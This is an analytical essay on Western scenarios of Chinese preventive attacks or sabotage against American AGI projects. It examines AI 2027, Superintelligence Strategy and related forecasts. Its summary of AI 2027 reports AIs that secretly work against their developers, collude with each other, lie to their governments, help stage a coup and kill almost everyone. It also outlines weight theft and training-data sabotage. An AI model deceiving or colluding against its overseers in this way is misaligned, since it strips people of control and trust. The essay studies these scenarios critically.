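# Would China Attack to Stop an American AGI Lead? What Western Scenarios Assume

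## What does it mean to attack a rival before it gains an AI lead?

Since 2024, American forecasters and strategists have written about whether China would attack American artificial intelligence (AI) projects to keep the United States from pulling decisively ahead. The attacks they consider range from hacking a laboratory's computers to firing missiles at its data centers. Several also discuss Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its own territory. The likelihood of such attacks depends partly on what AI becomes able to do and how much risk leaders in Beijing would accept to avoid falling behind.

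### The technology at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though writers differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection, lets each contributor choose a definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect it to follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successors, which would build better ones in turn. This runaway process is usually called an intelligence explosion.

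A government that meant to act before its rival reached AGI would have to judge how close the rival was, using loose definitions and poor evidence. Rendall and colleagues note that a few experts think AGI has already arrived, and that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

Compute is the hardware and processing power used to train and run AI, and much of it sits in large data centers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A rival could bomb a data center, which would destroy compute but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere. It could also steal the weights and catch up without destroying anything.

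A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

### Kinds of attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no atomic bomb and Israel wanted to stop it from building one. A preemptive attack aims to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

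Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's project by cyber, human or physical means, usually deniable. A kinetic strike is an attack with physical force, such as missiles or drones. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, was sabotage, while the Osirak raid was a kinetic strike. Both were preventive, so a preventive attack can take either form.

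The method of attack affects what the victim can prove. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a large kinetic strike would be obvious, whereas a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay covert. A threat of retaliation deters much less if the victim cannot tell whom to punish. Leaders might therefore approve covertly corrupting a training run even if they would never order a missile strike on Texas.

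An attack on an American AI project would normally be preventive, since the United States would be training a model and not preparing an invasion. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away. But a Chinese leadership that agreed with him would believe, in the last weeks before an American success, that an attack was imminent, and would consider its own strike preemptive.

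### The worry in three steps

The basic argument is that a lead in AI may become a lead in military power. The trailing state may expect to end up at its rival's mercy, so it may attack while it still can.

The argument that a lead in AI would bring military power rests mostly on speed. If AI does the work of scientists and engineers, it might compress decades of weapons development into a few years. Some writers think this could produce sensors that find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defense that nothing gets through, either of which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. He argues that a disarming first strike is extremely complex, that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender can respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from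 outside networks and other ways of delivering a warhead. If Fearon is right, a country with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Even a technically impossible first strike could frighten the trailing state into acting, because, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when each side has to guess at the other's capabilities, and she concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is the danger.

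In the final step, the trailing state acts on its fear. Alexander imagines that America is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, and that Beijing must consider "whether to lie down and die, versus do something dramatic". His example of something dramatic is kinetic strikes on American data centers, which he puts in parentheses with a question mark. He also sees room for a deal at that point, perhaps a joint international project, and leaves the reader to judge the odds.

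### From the atomic monopoly to the AI race

Americans argued over similar logic in the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was working to build its own. The best-known advocate of striking first was the mathematician John von Neumann. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, credited him with greatly strengthening the West in the nuclear arms race. American Heritage, in a notice of the book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes this remark to him: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is secondhand and its date is uncertain. According to the same notice, generals and members of Congress were making the same arguments. It calls the policy "pre-emptive" war, which shows how easily the terms are confused, since the case for bombing rested on what the Soviet Union would become.

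Scholars still dispute whether the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a campaigner for peace, advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1945 he proposed an international confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it refused after time for reflection, he wrote, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell did publicly espouse a form of preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that Russell urged a conditional threat meant to make war unnecessary. The dispute is partly about words, but attacking does differ from threatening to attack. The same distinction appears in the AI literature, where some authors predict sabotage and others hope that the prospect of sabotage alone will restrain everyone.

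*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study on a Pentagon website, adds Winston Churchill to the list and gives the reasoning that the West should have fought Hitler early, so it should fight Stalin while only the West had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949.

This precedent, which writers on AI often cite, fits China's position badly. When the United States debated an attack in the 1940s, it was ahead, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the AI scenarios, China is falling behind a country with one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. China's leaders might feel more desperate than Truman's government did, but they would also face far worse retaliation.

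Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made an early comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion sped up research enough, they argued, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then safely disarm it, with far less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to preserve its nuclear monopoly after 1945. They expected this prospect to make states race harder and put the research under government control.

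Bostrom's *Superintelligence* examined six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and the satellite, and found gaps of one to sixty months between the leader and the nearest follower. Gaps of that size would be decisive if the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, but probably not if it took decades. Bostrom thought that governments that saw the jump coming would try to nationalize projects at home and acquire foreign ones by espionage, bribery or conquest. A powerful state that could not acquire a foreign project might destroy it instead, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. The United States has a very effective deterrent, so Bostrom's point applies more readily to a great power bombing a small country's laboratory than to China bombing America's.

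Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea to a much wider audience with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay series released on June 4, 2024, according to Lawfare. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge in the 1991 Gulf War, in which 292 people died on the coalition side and between 20,000 and 50,000 on the Iraqi side. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, even against a nuclear deterrent. He wants the United States to offer China a deal once American victory is clear, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western efforts. In a footnote, he predicts that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy gains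 a permanent lead.

Aschenbrenner writes very little else in the chapter about a Chinese attack. The incentive he describes would apply to every country in the race, including America, and he does not discuss what Chinese leaders would risk by acting on it. He writes that he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party. He also thinks China could stay competitive by building more power plants and stealing American algorithms or weights. If China could catch up that way, it would have less reason to attack.

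### The main works and what they owe the reader

A scenario may be a prediction, a warning or an exercise. Someone who predicts a Chinese attack has to show that it is likely, while someone who warns of one has to show only that it could happen and would be bad enough to justify precautions. The designer of an exercise may stipulate the attack to see how people respond, so the stipulation is not evidence that China would attack. There is still a good case for such exercises. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, from the American research organization RAND, argues that policymakers often see a trend coming and still fail to plan for its hardest forms.

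Many works mix these purposes. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, tells a story in which China falls behind an American company, and presents it as a forecast. Alexander credits the supplements with turning it from a "cool story" into research. The five he names deal with compute, timelines, takeoff speed, security and the goals of AI systems. Judging by their subjects, none of them forecasts how leaders in Beijing weigh the risk of war.

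The proposal *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence and that this threat can deter the bid. It calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). RAND has published eight AGI futures, and researchers have run *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI races. Other studies examine the danger of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends steps to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes.

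| Work | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Forecast and call to action |
| *Intelligence Rising* (published lessons) | 2024 | Game |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | Deterrence proposal |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Forecast in story form |
| RAND's eight AGI futures | 2025 | Scenario set |
| Burdette and Demelash | 2025 | Study of preventive war |
| Kreps and colleagues | September 2025 | Collection of expert essays |
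| Frelinger and Mueller | 2026 | Strategy proposal |
| Rendall and colleagues | 2026 | Academic paper |

### What would Beijing believe, achieve and dare?

Each of these works, whatever its kind, makes assumptions about Chinese leaders, and three questions help to bring them out.

To launch a preventive attack, Beijing would have to believe that an American lead was coming, that the lead would be decisive, and that little time remained to stop it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of a preventive war. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

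An attack would achieve little if the United States could rebuild in a few weeks, or if the attackers hit the wrong buildings. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Strikes on data centers might do more damage, but they would mean open war between nuclear powers.

Whether a state would attack depends partly on its leaders' risk tolerance, the highest chance of a disastrous outcome, such as major war, that they would accept for a given gain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a state might do so again to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage. A scenario in which China is frightened and well equipped still doesn't establish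 that China would take that risk. In the late 1940s, the United States held back from using its atomic bombs even though prominent people urged it to use them.

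## What does China do in AI 2027 as it falls behind?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a race to superintelligence between two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the leader in the United States, and DeepCent, the leader in China. Chinese officials in the story talk several times about moving against Taiwan, and in one version they consider going to war. In practice, they steal, hack, spread propaganda, build up their own project and ask for a treaty. They never attack an American data center with physical force, even when their leader believes the United States could soon overthrow him.

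AI 2027 has a single storyline until October 2027, then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed with an AI that is secretly working against it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses to build safer models, and China catches up for a while.

### Talk of Taiwan, then a theft

In AI 2027, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute as of mid-2026. American export controls have forced it to rely on smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it fully.

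In AI 2027, China's leader starts to nationalize the country's AI research. Over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent and pool their ideas, data and chips. The state puts the collective's giant data center in a guarded Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and sends more than 80 percent of new chips there. Other Party members discuss extreme ways to cancel the West's advantage in chips. AI 2027 raises two as questions, a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion, then turns to espionage.

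AI 2027 gives more attention to espionage. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leaders must therefore choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal. This is the story's fullest account of Chinese leaders weighing a risk. They worry about wasting their one chance and do not consider American retaliation.

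In AI 2027, China waits to steal a model until OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, and the Chinese leadership orders the theft in February. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into 25 servers that hold copies of the model. The insider may be willing, coerced or unaware. The attackers copy a different 4 percent of the weights from each server, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and decrypt the pieces in China with stolen keys. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

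An AI that monitors OpenBrain's traffic detects the transfer, which shows unmistakable signs of a state operation. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, the first sabotage in the story. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is already inside the zone, which is cut off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

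China does not try to steal model weights a second time. In the spring, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centers, so copying its newest model would take more than three months. By then the copy would be out of date, because OpenBrain produces a much stronger model every few months. American intelligence agencies are also confident that they would see a larger operation coming.

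### August 2027

By August, both governments accept that an intelligence explosion is under way. China's share of world compute has fallen to 10 percent, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs speed up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain.

These multipliers measure how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than without it. In one month, DeepCent makes as much algorithmic progress as it would in ten months without AI, and OpenBrain makes 25 months' worth. A two-month lead therefore represents much more than two months of ordinary research, and it grows. The multipliers exclude gains from adding compute, which account for about half of AI progress. China is also behind in compute.

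Before American wiretaps catch its last spy, Beijing learns how capable Agent-3 is, how OpenBrain designed it, and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. A real government might be much less sure how close its rival was to AGI, but AI 2027 largely removes that uncertainty.

The Chinese leaders discuss their options more urgently than the Americans do. The doves want to try harder to steal the weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data center. The hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Neither faction gets its way. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, but Washington would rather widen its lead than sign a treaty.

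Washington meanwhile makes contingency plans in case it loses that lead. One is to take over the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. As a last resort, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centers. The idea comes up again in October, when OpenBrain's managers and government officials argue over whether to pause. Opponents of a pause say America could keep its lead during one only by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably require physical strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. They consider both extreme and unlikely.

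Nobody in Beijing proposes the equivalent attack on American data centers. Geography may be part of the reason, though Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say so. More than half of China's compute is at a single site, which makes it a much easier target than OpenBrain's campuses, which are spread across the United States.

China tries to influence American opinion. When a whistleblower reveals in October that OpenBrain's newest AI may be out of control, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help feed the backlash, as they have for years. China also joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause. A pause would help the side that is behind, so Beijing has a strategic reason to want one as well as a safety reason.

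### The race ending

In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to OpenBrain. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind and China is desperate for both countries to agree to a slowdown.

The General Secretary fears that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China, and Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that AI systems may turn against their builders. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public supports negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that he shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees.

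Fear is not enough to make China launch a preventive attack in AI 2027. Its leader believes that the American lead is real, that it threatens his rule and that time is short, and he has just failed to get a deal, yet China does not attack at this point. AI 2027 does not show how he responds to the refusal. It turns to how Agent-5 wins the trust of officials in Washington, and China next appears in early 2028, when its own AI has become mildly superhuman.

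By then Chinese leaders have little control over events. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries arm themselves heavily. In 2029 they sign a sham peace agreement designed by the AIs, and in 2030 the AI that has replaced both systems kills almost everyone.

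After early 2028, AIs are advising human leaders dishonestly, so the absence of a Chinese attack in that period is weak evidence of what the leaders themselves would risk. The few months before it are better evidence, especially the weeks after Washington turns down the treaty.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and DeepCent catches up. To protect the American position, the president uses emergency powers over industry to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent has.

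By December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but China increasingly fears that the American advantage in compute will produce an insurmountable lead. Its leaders want a mutual slowdown and "are considering going to war if they can't get it." Kokotajlo and colleagues add that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that it could catch the other cheating. The talks end without an agreement, but China does not go to war.

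The hostile moves that follow are unevenly divided.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Hacks and sabotages OpenBrain with partial success; considers war | Hacks and sabotages DeepCent, slowing it by about 25 percent; tightens export controls; requires location tracking on chips |
| February 2028 | Makes vague threats of war, possibly nuclear | Slows China's progress by 40 percent; adopts a plan to gain overwhelming superiority |
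| May 2028 | Builds advanced weapons and robots | Does the same, with the Pentagon first in line for robots |
| July 2028 | Its AI secretly offers to betray it | Its AI accepts the offer and tells the White House |
| 2030 | Loses its government in a coup that its own AI helps to arrange | Its AI helps to plan the coup; the United States gains control of a world government |

AI 2027 mentions Chinese sabotage of an American AI project in a note, though much of the later literature treats such sabotage as the main danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that each side is sabotaging the other and that OpenBrain suffers less, but they do not describe a particular Chinese operation or a decision to launch one. They say more about how American sabotage works. Some of the 25 percent loss comes from precautions, since DeepCent has to test its training data repeatedly in case the Americans have poisoned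 it. By February, American AIs are looking for ways to disrupt the zone's chip supply, electricity and small staff.

That same month, OpenBrain's AI sets out three choices for the president. He can hold back and let China overtake him, race until America can crush China or destroy it from within, or make a deal. The AI warns that if he races, China may realize what is happening and go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He decides to race, reasoning that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear.

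He is betting on how much risk China will accept, and in the story he is right. China puts up with the sabotage, builds its own robot factories and keeps negotiating. In July 2028 the two AIs write a treaty under which both countries will replace their chips with hardware that can run only a jointly designed AI. A hidden version of the treaty gives the United States most of the resources in space and offers to sell out China's government to the Americans. The American AI tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while the Chinese AI lies to its own government.

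In the slowdown ending, the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, protests break out in China around 2030. The Party's AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. The General Secretary in the race ending feared this outcome. Most people do well in the slowdown ending, but the Party loses power.

### Why does China hold back?

In AI 2027, China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2 even though they expect OpenBrain to detect it. They keep going after the theft leads to American cyberattacks and a military standoff near Taiwan. They seem willing to accept a serious confrontation but unwilling to start a war, at least over the period the story covers.

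There are several possible reasons why China's leaders refuse to start a war in AI 2027. They may think the chance of nuclear retaliation is too high, or that a strike would fail because OpenBrain's compute is so widely spread. They may still hope for a treaty, or they may not realize how little time they have left. Each of these would produce the same behavior. Leaders who expected a strike to fail would hold back whether or not they would risk nuclear war for one that worked. The story therefore doesn't provide even a rough estimate of China's risk tolerance.

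The note on the sentence about considering war cites the proposal *Superintelligence Strategy* and its comparison with nuclear deterrence. That comparison gives a reason why a trailing country might attack, but China refrains in the story, and the notes do not clearly explain why.

Dean (2025) predicts how well each country will protect its models in the supplement *Security Forecast*, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. He expects China to be especially afraid of sabotage because the United States will have increasingly capable AI hackers. He thinks this fear and an early start on centralizing research will lead China to reach the highest level of security in late 2027, a few months before the United States. At that level, China would have a 95 percent chance of protecting its model weights against an operation with about 1,000 experts and a budget of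 up to a billion dollars.

In Dean's forecast, Beijing spends much of 2027 preparing to be attacked. He defines the success of sabotage as the share of the rival's growth in research speed that it prevents. This measures the effect of an attack, which would be the same whether the leaders who ordered it were cautious or reckless. His projections also follow the race ending and stop in December 2027, before China threatens war in February 2028.

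According to the web edition of *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the scenario. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments or companies and decide what each would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be concrete and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. But even if everyone playing China had held back, that would mainly show what the participants expected of Beijing, and none of them was risking a real war.

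More importantly, China's restraint in the race ending is stronger evidence of what the authors expect than its restraint in the slowdown ending. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome, so China's restraint there is part of their best guess about the future. They wrote the slowdown ending afterward to show something more hopeful, and chose the events most likely to leave humans in control. A nuclear war over Taiwan would have fit that purpose poorly.

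The race ending in *AI 2027* is only one possible path, so the lack of a Chinese attack in it doesn't show that its authors consider one very unlikely. Even if they thought China had a one in four chance of attacking after Washington rejected the treaty, the most likely single story would still be one in which it did not attack. The scenario's talk of war isn't a prediction of war either.

### Alexander's separate remark

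In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that China might consider striking American data centers, which goes further than AI 2027, the story he helped write. He says the post gives his own opinions, which the rest of the team does not necessarily endorse.

Alexander puts China three months behind, the same gap DeepCent faces in November 2027 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, China asks for the kind of deal that Alexander considers the best case, the United States refuses, and no strike follows. Alexander presents a strike as something China might consider, so his remark does not contradict the scenario, but it is wrong to quote it as the plot of *AI 2027*.

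He supports the remark with an analogy to nuclear weapons. He argues that if only one country were about to have them and willing to use them, its rival could either surrender or try a desperate gambit to destroy the program. The United States could also have struck first in the 1940s, and he says it did not "because we weren't psychos, but the logic is sound."

The Soviet Union spied on the American atomic project, built its own bomb and put up with four years of vulnerability, which was neither of the options Alexander gives its leaders. China does much the same in *AI 2027*, stealing model weights instead of atomic secrets, but the race ends too quickly for the theft to bring it level. In his joke about psychos, Alexander also concedes that sane leaders can see a sound argument for attacking and still not act on it.

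### The later change to the dates

On November 22, 2025, the authors added a note to the web edition of *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about its timing. They write that they do not know when AGI will arrive and that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The note does not change the Chinese side of the plot.

The dates still affect China's choices. In its original text, AI 2027 already said that the progress it placed in 2027 might happen up to about five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, the events between the theft in February and the rejected treaty in November would take almost four years. China would have time to attempt another theft, make more of its own chips or keep negotiating, any of which would weaken the case for a desperate attack. It would also have time to prepare for a war over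 Taiwan.

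## Why does mutual assured AI malfunction predict Chinese sabotage?

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders who fear that American AI could end their rule keep asking for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month earlier, in March 2025, predicts that a great power in that position would turn to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

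*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. The paper's evidence is strongest on how vulnerable AI projects are and weakest on whether leaders would order an attack.

### From superintelligence to restraint

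Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it could develop weapons that no one else could resist. If the rival could not control it, the AI might disempower or kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building it. Beijing would therefore feel safe only if it trusted the United States both to keep a superintelligence under control and not to use it against China.

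If the rival keeps control of its AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues, a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But the Spaniards also had the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies, and the Aztecs, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

They expect the gap to come from an intelligence recursion, their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, quotes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI could speed up AI research. It also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. These remarks are evidence about the technology and American companies' plans, but not about what Chinese leaders believe.

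The next step in the argument is that AI projects are easier to damage than to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja give concrete reasons for this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all this would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that nobody can currently prevent sabotage or a missile strike by a well-resourced state. They think either could stop work at a particular data center almost instantly, although stopping a whole country's AI development would be much harder.

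Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang then conclude that states will use this ability. If a rival races toward a monopoly, they write, "states will not sit by quietly". They base this conclusion on what any state would want, not on evidence about how leaders in Beijing weigh risks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the proposal refers to rival countries in general. They cast China as the attacker to make the argument easier to examine.

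The reply to critics adds two arguments for this step. First, intelligence agencies spy on rivals, and cyber commands prepare attacks on them, even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect Chinese agencies to have plans for disrupting American data centers, but a much weaker reason to expect China's leaders to carry them out, since governments keep many war plans that they never use. Second, the reply draws a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But there a nuclear superpower acted against a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons, whereas China would be attacking a nuclear superpower.

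In the last step, every state foresees the sabotage and so does not try for a monopoly, which is the parallel with MAD. If the argument is right, China may never have to attack, because the United States will hold back.

### What would the sabotage consist of?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank possible hostile acts from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, because an attacker has to know what to target. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might tamper with training data or model weights so that the finished model performs badly and its developers do not know why. Open cyberattacks come third, for instance on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, followed by kinetic strikes on data centers. The most severe step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

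"Superintelligence Strategy" confidently predicts that states will disable threatening projects, but it is more tentative about the more severe forms of attack. It says some leaders may contemplate kinetic strikes, but that these will probably be unnecessary. So it would be wrong to cite the paper as predicting that Chinese missiles will hit American data centers. Its firm prediction would come true even if China only hacked a training run.

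Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also consider what would happen if the United States openly tried for a monopoly. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a program to develop AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In their diagram of where such a project could lead, the outcome depends on whether China cripples the project, whether the Americans outpace China, whether they keep control of the recursion, and whether they end up with superintelligence or a superweapon.

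In the path they spell out, China does not cripple the project. The Americans stay ahead and keep control, but obtain neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. They conclude that extreme escalation is the typical outcome and human extinction the worst foreseeable one. The example shows how a failed project could still damage relations between the two countries. It does little to support the prediction of sabotage, because China only condemns the United States and the diagram has no probabilities.

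### A prediction and a proposal

MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence and a proposal for making the threat of sabotage safer. A reader might accept only the prediction and want the United States to defeat the sabotage, or accept only the proposal, doubting that sabotage will happen by itself but wanting governments to make the threat more believable.

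Under the proposal, governments would discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond to each, to make a small attack less likely to grow into a war. Developers would build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Countries would avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to pull far ahead. They would also let others verify what they were doing, for example by tracking the location of chips and allowing AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Deterrence is one of three parts of the wider strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

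Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction from the proposal more clearly than the original authors did. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published in December 2025, reduces the prediction to three claims and attaches a credence, or degree of confidence, to each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
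|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| If so, China will attack, and delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that threats or attacks keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. By his definitions, the first two claims together imply a 42 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by six months. The third claim lowers the figure because the United States might continue despite the delay.

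His second claim requires China to be both willing to attack and able to succeed, so his estimate of its willingness alone must be at least the 60 percent he gives the claim. That figure doesn't show how far China would go, because a successful hack and a missile strike would both count. He expects the likelihood of an attack to fall steeply with its severity. His examples, from least to most severe, are cyberattacks, hiring American criminals to cut cables, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the continental United States.

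Delaney also considers the view that people should help both countries improve their AI slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about this, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make AI safe, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China. One of his suggestions for those who favor MAIM is to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence, which would hardly be necessary if China's leaders were already as worried as the prediction requires.

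### Would Beijing see the danger?

The prediction requires Chinese leaders to expect an American monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Chinese leaders will be confident enough of one to risk war. They argue that China was only about six months behind between 2022 and 2025 and could perhaps stay competitive by stealing American models.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the danger, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign leadership reasons and values outcomes as one's own side would. The assumption may be correct, but they cite no Chinese official, document or doctrine to support it.

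Others who look at Chinese views find less alarm. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not, for now, see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that they view the competition as gradual and consider using AI as important as having the best model. Delaney, too, thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He still puts the probability of his first claim at 70 percent, because he expects China to watch American progress closely and grow more alarmed as AI becomes more powerful. The available evidence suggests that Chinese analysts do not share the alarm, but both men summarize Chinese opinion secondhand, and that opinion could change quickly after a dramatic advance.

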